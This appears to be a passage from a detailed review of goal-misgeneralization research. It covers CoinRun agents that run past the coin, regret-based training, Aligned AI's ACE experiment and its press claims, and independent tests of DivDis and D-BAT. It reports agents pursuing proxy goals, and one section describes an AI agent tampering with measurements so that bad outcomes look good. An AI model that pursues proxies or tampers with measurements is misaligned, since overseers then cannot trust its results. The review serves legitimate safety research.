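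These savings depend on one of the heads having learned the intended feature. In the four-part collages, the best of DivDis's four heads classified the small photographs correctly 53.4% of the time. If the photograph was the intended feature, there was no good head to select, however many labels were used.

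## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

OpenAI researchers built CoinRun to measure whether game-playing agents learn skills or only memorize their training levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). Any collision with an obstacle kills the character, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

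The new levels in this benchmark come from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin is always at the far right. A high score shows that an agent can cross unfamiliar terrain, but an agent that only runs right scores as well as one that heads for the coin.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested agents' goals by training them with the coin in its usual place and then testing them on levels where it was in a random spot that the character could reach. The coin was worth 10 points. Training normally used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

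On the altered levels, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened with several random seeds. Aligned AI later reran the standard agent as a baseline for its own method.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin and reach the end if the coin were invisible. Their agents did so slightly less often, so they may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

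They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents run past it far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. These levels serve the same purpose as a few labelled photographs of lions in snow, because an agent that runs past the coin there gets no reward.

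Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind. (This is a different Shah from the one who measured simplicity bias.) They used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and averaged their results over 10 random seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. Their standard agent also ran to the end of the level. Its reward was nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so they concluded that it took coins only by accident. This result is slightly stronger than Langosco and colleagues' result, and the different algorithm or network may explain the difference.

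Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end during training. Agents trained with coins only 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin a long way in a few training levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it a short way in most of them. Both changes worked, which suggests that the coin is not hard to learn once running right is no longer enough. But in both experiments, the agent received the true reward on the altered levels.

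### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which a network has two outputs: an actor, which gives the probability of each move, and a critic, which estimates the future return. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. The finished agent uses only the actor to choose moves.

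The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although these maps alone could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

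They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had learned the same goal, the character should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "get to the wall".

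The actor and critic share most of their network, but the critic has to estimate how far away the reward is, because later rewards count for less. At the discount factor used here, 0.999 per step, a 10-point coin is worth about 9.0 points from 100 steps away and 7.4 from 300. A landmark such as the wall helps with that estimate. The actor only needs to know which way to go. This may be why they learned different proxies, but Langosco and colleagues did not test that explanation. They attribute the difference more generally to different inductive biases.

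Examining one part of a network is therefore an unreliable way to identify "the goal". A researcher who looked only at the critic would predict that the agent stops at the wall, and would be wrong every time. A critic might also learn to value the coin correctly while the actor still runs past it, so checking the critic would not show that the agent is safe to use.

The permeable wall also shows that CoinRun has more than two candidate goals, since "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fit the training levels. A method that learns two reward hypotheses could learn "reach the wall" and "move right", which are both wrong. Unlabelled levels with the coin moved would distinguish "reach the coin" from the other two, but distinguishing those two from each other would require changing the wall as well.

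In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, adding a second head to the agent's existing features would not produce a coin-seeking hypothesis, and the features would have to change.

### Mazes, keys and chests

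Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games. In the first, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, whereas in CoinRun a little variety was enough.

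In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Keys and reward were not completely correlated in this game. The agent probably learned to collect keys as a proxy for reward because it finds keys more often than it opens chests, and nearly every key led to a reward in training.

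The remaining game tested colour against shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. A later study found a more complicated explanation than the apparent preference for colour.

### How the random seed changes the goal

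Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found that shrinking the original game's picture to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

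They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most agents remained competent.

The explanation is that a computer stores an image in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. A green line does not show up in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red sees only the gem. An agent that relies on green sees both objects, and the line has the shape it learned to reach.

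Further tests mostly supported this. With a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between the lines also helped predict whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. However, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

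Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably never see that behavior.

The seed should matter most when two features are about equally easy to use, as the red and green channels are. In CoinRun, running right seems much easier to learn than finding the coin, and different seeds lead to the same proxy. Retraining with new seeds may therefore produce several hypotheses in one game and only one in another. The hypotheses may also not match human categories. People would describe this choice as "colour or shape", but the agents' preferences depended largely on which channel they happened to use.

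In more recent maze experiments, by contrast, shape affected agents' choices more than colour did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes and tested them on pairs of objects. The comparison between shape and colour rests on the 12 agents that trained on a single goal with no other object present, each with only one random seed. Because results varied so much with the seed in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, this does not establish a general preference for shape, but it is evidence against a general preference for colour.

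Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then on another. The agents kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second goal did not have. If this also happens in games like CoinRun, training a finished agent on a few corrective levels may not fully remove its old proxy. Langosco and colleagues included randomly placed coins from the start of training, so their 2% result does not show whether later correction would work.

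### Finding the rare levels that matter

Designers who already know about the proxy can easily add levels that separate it from the intended goal. If they don't know about it, such levels may be too rare in the training set to have much effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common such levels need to be, using three grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues.

With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents in a maze with cheese usually in the corner and in a version of Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other games.

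Their remedy, minimax-regret training, does not require anyone to know the proxy in advance. It uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the return that the agent's policy π achieves there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs past the coin in those levels loses only about 0.001 per level on average, and ordinary training may never correct this. But its regret on such a level is close to 1, so an adversary that picks levels by regret will keep choosing similar ones until the agent learns to take the coin.

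Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets after training, so it cannot do badly there by pursuing a proxy. The guarantee is weaker if the policy sees only part of the level.

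Real training methods only approximate the adversary. The researchers tested two:

- Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, stores levels on which the agent has high regret and trains on them again. It can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, which gives it more ways to find difficult ones.

Both methods must estimate regret, because the best possible return is usually unknown. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus its current average return. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best return exactly, which was possible only because the games were simple.

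In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. It could work even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, if ACCEL's random changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

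Results with the practical estimate were less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training did. The distinguishing levels there had many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. Its best past return was far below what was possible, so its estimated regret was small and the adversary overlooked those levels.

Better regret estimates may help. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose one that identifies challenging levels better than existing estimates do, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance on new levels in general, so we don't yet know whether their estimate would also fix the failure in Keys and Chests.

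### What the remedy needs

Minimax-regret training requires distinguishing levels and a reliable reward on them. The first condition is often reasonable when training in a simulator, because a program can generate a very wide range of situations. The second is harder to meet, because a reward function that works in ordinary cases may be wrong in the unusual ones that the adversary is designed to find. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the wall, minimax-regret training would produce an agent that very reliably goes to the wall.

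Aligned AI's unlabelled levels do not meet the second condition. Both terms in the regret formula depend on the true reward, so the adversary cannot distinguish a level where the agent succeeds from one where it runs past the coin. Adding more unlabelled levels would not change this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels and look for behavior that is safe despite the uncertainty.

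Shah and colleagues had earlier listed a similar idea among possible remedies. A system could keep all the functions that do well in training and defer to people when those functions disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that the system may become too cautious if it acts only when all the functions agree, and that computing them all would be difficult.

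## ACE on CoinRun: two reward hypotheses from unlabelled levels

Aligned AI's 2023 experiment tested a small version of that idea. Its ACE agent keeps two of the reward functions that fit the training levels, rather than all of them, and a person chooses between the two once instead of stepping in whenever the functions disagree. Since the agent received no reward on levels with the coin moved, its reward data could not distinguish the coin goal from the wall goal.

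### Turning rewards into pictures

Armstrong and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 labelled levels for 200 million steps, the same amounts that Langosco and colleagues normally used. This agent could already run, jump and avoid monsters, but it had no reason to go for a coin that was not at the end of the level.

To find a better reward function, Armstrong and colleagues treated rewards as an image-classification problem. Each example was a pair of frames from the game plus a bar encoding the agent's action, labelled "rewarded" or "unrewarded". The frames can show what changed and the bar shows what the agent did, so each example contains roughly the input to a reward function. As with the huskies and lions, a classifier can fit the labels in two ways, by detecting contact with the coin or arrival at the wall.

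Starting from the frames may have helped because they show the coin, which Trinh and colleagues suspect is missing from the agent's internal state.

### Fifty levels, fifty steps each

ACE also needs unlabelled examples. The agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, heading mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. That gives at most 2,500 steps, or one for every 80,000 steps of the original training.

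Very few of these steps can distinguish the two goals. If each hypothesis gives reward only at the moment of contact, a level contains at most one rewarded step for each goal, because touching the coin ends the level and the wall goal gives reward only on the first arrival. At most 100 of the 2,500 steps can therefore conflict, a mix rate of 4%. The real rate was probably lower, because a 50-step run may reach neither the coin nor the wall. So this version of CoinRun resembles the rare-conflict cases for which Aligned AI designed HappyFaces. D-BAT would be a poor fit because it pushes for disagreement on every unlabelled example.

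The rightward exploration matters too. An agent that wandered at random would mostly collect images of the area around its starting point, whereas one that heads right will come across coins and sometimes the end of the level. Heading right was a sensible choice, but the people who chose it already knew about the coin and the wall. In a game where the informative situations lay elsewhere, the same policy might collect 2,500 steps without a single conflict. As with the digit images, the hypotheses depend on the unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning those data depend on where the agent goes.

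### The unpublished loss

ACE used the labelled and unlabelled examples to produce two reward hypotheses, one for getting the coin and one for going right. Although this is the central step of the experiment, Armstrong and colleagues do not state the loss that ACE minimized.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman had earlier published an Aligned AI post about separating two features in photographs of tanks. When a reader asked for technical details, the reply was that the method implemented the group's ideas on concept extrapolation and that the specifics would be in a forthcoming paper.

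Daniels and colleagues published an ACE loss in 2025 that selects the unlabelled images on which two heads differ most. They tested it on images and text, not on agents, and they describe ACE as a class of algorithms, so the 2023 agent may have used a different loss despite the shared name.

Their settings would not transfer directly to CoinRun. Their lower bound of 0.1 would select 250 of the 2,500 steps. If no more than 100 steps contain a real conflict, at least 150 of the selected ones would be false disagreements. A more realistic bound of 0.02 would select no examples with the batches of 64 unlabelled examples that Daniels and colleagues used for images. Split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, it comes to 0.64 examples of each kind, which their formula rounds down to zero. The CoinRun version must therefore have differed somehow. It may have used larger batches, a sample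 containing more of the informative steps, hypotheses that also respond to a coin nearby, or a different loss.

### One choice between two images

Next, a person sees two images, one with a high reward under the first hypothesis and one with a high reward under the second, and says which situation deserves the reward. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, which is why Aligned AI describes the method as needing one bit of human feedback. The answer serves the same purpose as Lee and colleagues' single well-chosen label.

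The question is easy to answer because the images are easy to read, but approving a single image gives the agent a whole reward function. An image of the character touching a coin halfway along a level fits "reach the coin", but it also fits a function that rewards landing on a certain kind of platform where coins often happened to be in the 50 explored levels. Showing several images from the same hypothesis would make such a mistake easier to spot, with little extra effort.

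With an image classifier, choosing a head is the last step, since that head already gives the answers people want. A reward function only scores what happens in the game, so the agent still has to learn how to earn a high score. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trained the agent on the chosen hypothesis for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original training. The extra training could be this short because the agent could already get through a level.

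They also trained a version that does without the person. The "prudent" agent uses the average of the two hypotheses as its reward:

$$R_{\text{prudent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{coin}} + R_{\text{right}}\right)$$

Each goal is worth half a point, so the agent has a reason to pursue both. Because touching the coin ends the level, it can earn the full point only by going to the right-hand end first and then returning for the coin. Averaging rewards can mislead when two goals conflict more seriously than these do.

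### The four scores

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. Their baseline alternated at random between moving right and jumping right, without reacting to anything on the screen.

| Agent | Coins collected | Gain over baseline | Gain over standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | – |
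| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 6.29 points |
| ACE agent, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 12.57 points |

Surprisingly, the baseline reaches more than half the coins by blindly running and jumping to the right. A success rate of 59% is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is looking for coins. The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline probably comes from dodging monsters and lava.

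With this many test levels, luck in the draw of levels can explain very little. The standard error of a success rate p over n levels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 0.2 percentage points for each agent. The gap between the ACE agent and the standard agent is about 40 times the standard error of their difference. This calculation covers variation between levels only. It says nothing about how much the scores would change if Aligned AI repeated the training with new random seeds.

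Aligned AI described the result as a four-fold improvement. This compares the gains over the baseline (16.20 / 3.63 = 4.46), not the total number of coins collected. Over 50,000 levels, the ACE agent collected about 35,850 coins, 21% more than the standard agent's 29,565 or so.

Subtracting the baseline is reasonable because it removes the coins that an agent would hit by accident, but it leaves a very small number to divide by. If the standard agent had scored one point higher, the same ACE result would have been a 3.5-fold improvement, and one point lower would have made it 6.2-fold. The difference of 12.57 points is a steadier measure. The standard agent missed 40.87% of the coins and the ACE agent missed 28.30%, so ACE removed about three in ten of the misses.

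On this measure, the prudent agent, which pursued both goals, did no better than the designers would on average if they picked a hypothesis by tossing a coin instead of having a human choose. Half the time they would get the ACE agent, which scored 71.70%. The other half they would get an agent trained to go right, which would presumably score about as well as the standard agent, at 59.13%. The average is 65.42%, the same as the prudent agent's score. However, pursuing both goals did avoid the risk of a bad guess.

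### "No new reward information"

Armstrong and colleagues write that the ACE agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is accurate for the prudent agent, which never receives a reward on the levels with the coin moved and is never told which goal is right. It still outperforms the standard agent by 6.29 points.

For the agent that scored 71.70%, the statement holds only if "reward information" means the signal that the game sends during play. An image with a high reward under the coin hypothesis and a low one under the other can only come from a level where the coin is away from the end. A person who says that this image deserves the reward is therefore giving information about the true reward in the levels where the agent was supposed to have none.

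The experiment deserves credit for needing only one answer from a person. Langosco and colleagues' remedy used true rewards on about 2,000 levels, though they were not trying to find the smallest number that would work. ACE's contribution is to reduce all the possible reward functions to two before the person answers. Still, half of the ACE agent's advantage over the standard agent appears only after that answer.

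At the time, Aligned AI also mentioned methods that choose the best reward without human feedback, but it did not describe them. Such a method probably could not work from the CoinRun data alone, since both hypotheses fit all of it. It would need some other basis for preferring one, such as a general rule about which kinds of goals people tend to have.

### Whether the challenge is solved

The ACE agent missed more than a quarter of the coins in CoinRun, which the 2023 paper presents as a solved challenge. Unless those coins were out of reach, the agent has not solved CoinRun in the ordinary sense. It closed 36% of the gap between the baseline's 55.50% and a perfect score.

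A more favourable reading is that ACE solved the goal problem and the remaining misses are failures of skill. An agent can pursue the right goal and still fall into lava, run into a monster or get stuck until the level times out. Armstrong and colleagues do not separate such failures from cases where the agent pursued the wrong goal, so their figures can neither confirm nor rule out this reading.

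The ACE agent gets the coin on 71.70% of levels, which is consistent with a wide range of behaviour. At one extreme, it goes for the coin on every level but sometimes fails to reach it, so it has learned the intended goal and needs more practice. At the other, it goes for the coin on only 31% of levels, always gets it there, and plays like the standard agent on the rest, so it still has the proxy most of the time. The standard agent gets the coin 59.13% of the time, so this mix would also give about 72% (0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 59.13). The truth is probably nearer the first extreme, because perfect play on any large set of CoinRun levels is unlikely after so little retraining. A simple count of how the missed levels ended would have been much better evidence than this guess.

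More training on the chosen reward might make a clumsy agent more skilled, but it would not correct a slightly wrong reward hypothesis.

### Turning back for the coin

Some of the best evidence that the goal changed comes from videos of the agents. On one short level, both agents jump over the coin and land to the right of it. The ACE agent then jumps back and takes the coin, while the standard agent continues to the wall and jumps against it indefinitely. A habit of running right cannot explain why the ACE agent moves left, which suggests that the coin is its goal.

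Another level is less clear. The coin is on an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight for the coin, while the standard agent never leaves the left-hand side. In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) attributes the difference to the agents' goals. An agent that has to reach the right-hand end must get past the monsters, but one that only needs the coin can finish the level without passing them.

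That explanation is plausible, but a bolder version of the standard agent would also move right here, so the ACE agent's behaviour on this level could reflect either a different goal or less caution. The level also shows that the standard agent does not always fail by running past the coin. Some of the 12.57 points may come from levels where the standard agent gets stuck before reaching the coin, and on those levels the extra training could help just by getting the agent moving.

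The company picked both levels as examples, so they show what the ACE agent can do but not how often it does it. The share of test levels on which an agent passes the coin and then comes back for it would be easy to compute, and it would measure the goal more directly than the success rate does, because the always-right baseline would score zero.

### What the company told the public

Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, makes stronger claims than the paper. It says that the company was the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark, and that ACE works out that it should go for the coin "even without new reward information – just as a human would". It does not mention the scores or the person who chooses between the two images. CoinRun has no pass mark, so it is unclear what surpassing the benchmark means. Rebecca Gorman, the company's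 co-founder and chief executive, called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and spoke of cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen.

Kahn was more careful, adding that the method would have to hold up in real-world testing. He also gave the scores, 59% and 72%, so readers could judge the size of the claim. But two details in his account are misleading. He compared the standard agent with one "performing random actions", but the baseline always goes right, which is a much better strategy in this game than acting at random. He also wrote that ACE tests which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but the new levels contain no rewards, so they provide no evidence for one hypothesis over the other. In the experiment, a person chose between them.

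Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with about half of the 50 examples, and that the company wanted to reach "zero-shot" learning, in which a system identifies the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data. Kahn connected this to a 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The CoinRun result is far from use in a self-driving car, because the ACE agent could explore 50 levels, wait for a person's answer and train for another 100,000 steps, while a car about to hit someone can do none of these.

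Gorman also said that a patent for ACE was pending, and the company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. A footnote in the 2025 ACE paper still describes the method as "patent pending". Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, has since argued for keeping this kind of work private or under patent. He says that research on extending human values to new situations will also make AI systems more capable, and that the two effects cannot be separated. A company can hold the research back and license it to organizations it trusts, whereas an academic group is expected to publish. He wrote this three years after the CoinRun experiment, so it may not explain why the 2023 paper leaves out the loss. He acknowledges that openness brings more scrutiny and feedback, but thinks the possible need for secrecy reduces that advantage.

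### The case that the method is general

Aligned AI presented CoinRun as one use of a general method. It said ACE works with any type of model, applies to classification as well as reinforcement learning, and can handle images, text and tables. ACE needs no human input beyond the one bit of feedback.

The evidence offered alongside CoinRun came from image classifiers. In one example, the labelled images showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue one. ACE separated the two features, although a coloured bar is much easier to detect than an expression. A reader asked how this could work without a lot of pre-training or knowledge of the subject, and how anyone could be sure that the two hypotheses were colour and expression. The classifier's hypotheses can be checked with test images that mix the features, but checking a reward hypothesis in a game takes a test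 like the one with the walk-through wall.

The tank photographs come from an old machine learning story about a classifier that learned to recognize cloudy weather because all the photographs of tanks were taken on a cloudy day. Aligned AI recreated the problem, and Armstrong reports that ACE told darkness apart from tanks. He also warns against reading too much into such tests. A large image model could probably pass this one without being able to extend a concept to new situations, because it has seen so many tanks and forests that the test images are no longer unfamiliar. He proposes controlling what information an algorithm can use as well as what the test contains, but outsiders cannot easily check these controls when the algorithm is unpublished.

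Daniels and colleagues' work on measurement tampering is the most detailed support for the claim of generality. A classifier has to distinguish real good outcomes from fake ones, where an AI agent has interfered with the measurements. In the trusted training data, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to two small language models, each on a different dataset, and treated the untrusted data, about 10% of which were fakes, as unlabelled. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a real good outcome above a fake one. On one dataset, ACE came within 0.01 of the best existing method, which scored 0.985. On the other, it scored below the best method's 0.961 but much higher than the remaining baselines.

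In this task, tampering can make a bad outcome look good, but no agent in these datasets tampers when the outcome really is good. So whenever the two heads disagree, the head that classifies the outcome as bad must be the intended one, and nobody has to choose between them. In CoinRun, the heads can disagree in both directions, over coins away from the wall and walls without coins, so a person had to choose for the ACE agent.

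## What outside researchers have checked

Aligned AI's CoinRun result depends on three claims: that standard agents learn the wrong goal in this game, that diversification can separate features that always occur together in labelled images, and that diversification can give a game-playing agent the right reward. Outside researchers have tested some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

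The failure of standard agents is well established, as three groups outside Aligned AI (Langosco et al., Shah et al. and Trinh et al.) have trained CoinRun agents that pursued the wrong goal. The claim about image classifiers also has outside support, since separate groups developed DivDis and D-BAT and others have retested both methods.

The claim about rewards in CoinRun rests on Aligned AI's own experiment. Searches of arXiv and the web, including one for code, found no independent replication. Replication would have been hard for an outsider in 2023, because Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and do not give its loss function. In an earlier post, *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, the company had invited readers to sign up as alpha testers. In the press coverage, Kahn cites nobody outside the company on whether the result holds up.

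The standard agent's score in the 2023 paper differed from the one that Langosco and colleagues had published. According to a footnote, one of those researchers confirmed that the two papers used different baselines and that Aligned AI's scoring method was reasonable, but did not rerun the experiment.

### An independent study of DivDis and D-BAT

The most detailed outside test of diversification is *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and IBM Research. None of them co-wrote the DivDis, D-BAT or ACE papers. They ran DivDis and D-BAT using the developers' published code and varied the unlabelled data, the network and the number of hypotheses. They did not test ACE, whose loss had not yet been published.

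In each run, the researchers scored the hypothesis that did best on the test images. They reasoned that human help can't select a hypothesis the method never found. The scores are upper limits on what a user would get, since a user might choose a worse hypothesis.

Benoit and colleagues confirmed that diversification helps on Waterbirds-CC, the version of the bird photographs in which the background always matches the bird. With a common image network, ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on the worst group was 30.1% for ordinary training, 67.7% for D-BAT and 70.5% for DivDis. Lee and colleagues had reported 7.0% for ordinary training and 82.4% for DivDis, so DivDis's gain over ordinary training shrank from 75 points to 40. Benoit and colleagues switched off DivDis's image augmentation to make the comparison with D-BAT fair, and they used a standard copy of Waterbirds, whereas Lee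 and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset. Either change could account for some of the difference.

The study is best known for showing that results depend on the mix rate, with drops of up to 30 points on images that join a digit to a vehicle. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while a version of DivDis that trains its models in turn scored 84.8% and 86.1%. At 0.5, where DivDis should do better in theory, D-BAT scored 3.3 points lower. At 1, where D-BAT should do better, the DivDis version scored no worse. Both methods fell to about 74% when the unlabelled faces contained no conflicts. The researchers did not test CelebA at the low mix rates that are likely in CoinRun.

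On the digit-and-vehicle images, Benoit and colleagues found that changing how heavily the loss penalizes agreement did not fix a bad match between method and data. The pattern stayed the same even when they picked the best penalty weight separately for each mix rate.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

The study also contains a proof that heads can be very diverse and all useless. Suppose four unlabelled photographs have the true labels husky, husky, lion, lion. One can choose seven other labellings so that any two of the seven agree on at most two photographs, yet none gets more than two right. Two of these labellings are "husky, lion, husky, lion" and "husky" four times.

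The general construction comes from error-correcting codes, which use strings of bits that differ from one another in many places. For N photographs, it gives 2N − 1 labellings, each no more accurate than guessing. For 2,048 examples, slightly fewer than the CoinRun agent could have collected, it gives 4,095 labellings, each a separate hypothesis. A large enough network could learn any of them while still fitting the labelled data perfectly.

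Neural networks favour some labellings over others, and Benoit and colleagues measured how strongly this holds for learned hypotheses. They took a hypothesis, trained two new networks on its labels from different starting points, and recorded how often the two agreed on new images. A labelling that suits the network gives high agreement. On Waterbirds, random labels scored 0.55 and the true bird labels 0.84. Hypotheses from D-BAT scored 0.89 and those from DivDis 0.91, so both methods had found rules that suit the network.

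But those rules were not about birds. The networks in that test had no pretraining, and their worst-group accuracy was below 30%. When the researchers started from a pretrained network, worst-group accuracy more than doubled, though the agreement scores hardly changed. So what a second head learns depends heavily on what is already easy for the network to learn.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of network and pretraining. The table gives results for six of them, in percent. Office-Home is a set of images of everyday objects in 65 categories. The task was to train on product photographs and clip art, then recognize ordinary photographs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-50. MoCo-v2, MAE and Dino pretrain networks without labels.

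| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
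| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, Dino | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which networks would do well. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than diversification. D-BAT raised the best network's score by 3.3 points, and DivDis lowered it by 5.2.

This matters for CoinRun because Armstrong and colleagues do not say which network produced their two reward hypotheses or whether it was pretrained. Someone who repeated the experiment with a different network and failed would not know whether the method or the network caused the failure.

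Adding more hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of network. CoinRun has at least three candidate goals (the coin, the wall and moving right), so a third head is an obvious thing to try. With the MoCo-v2 network, DivDis scored 49.4% on Waterbirds-CC with two heads and 48.4% with five. It did worse with 64 heads than with a few, possibly because its loss averages over every pair of heads and becomes hard to optimize. D-BAT's second model scored 57.1% with a vision transformer, but its third, fourth and fifth models all scored around 45%.

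The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. The researchers divided ten kinds of object into two classes of five and found two spurious labellings, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. The labelled set contained only images on which both labellings matched the true classes. They then ran D-BAT with the same labelled images and two different unlabelled sets. When the true classes in the unlabelled set always contradicted the simple network's spurious labelling, that network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. When they always contradicted ResNet-18's spurious labelling, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

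The experiment is artificial and covers only D-BAT, but it shows that an engineer can't choose a network before collecting the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other kinds of data, but they tested only images. Rubinstein and colleagues later found that DivDis and D-BAT added little diversity on ImageNet, which is also image data.

Results transfer poorly even between image datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods for reducing spurious correlations across different benchmarks. Methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++. A good result on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a platform game.

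### Why the 2025 ACE paper is not a replication

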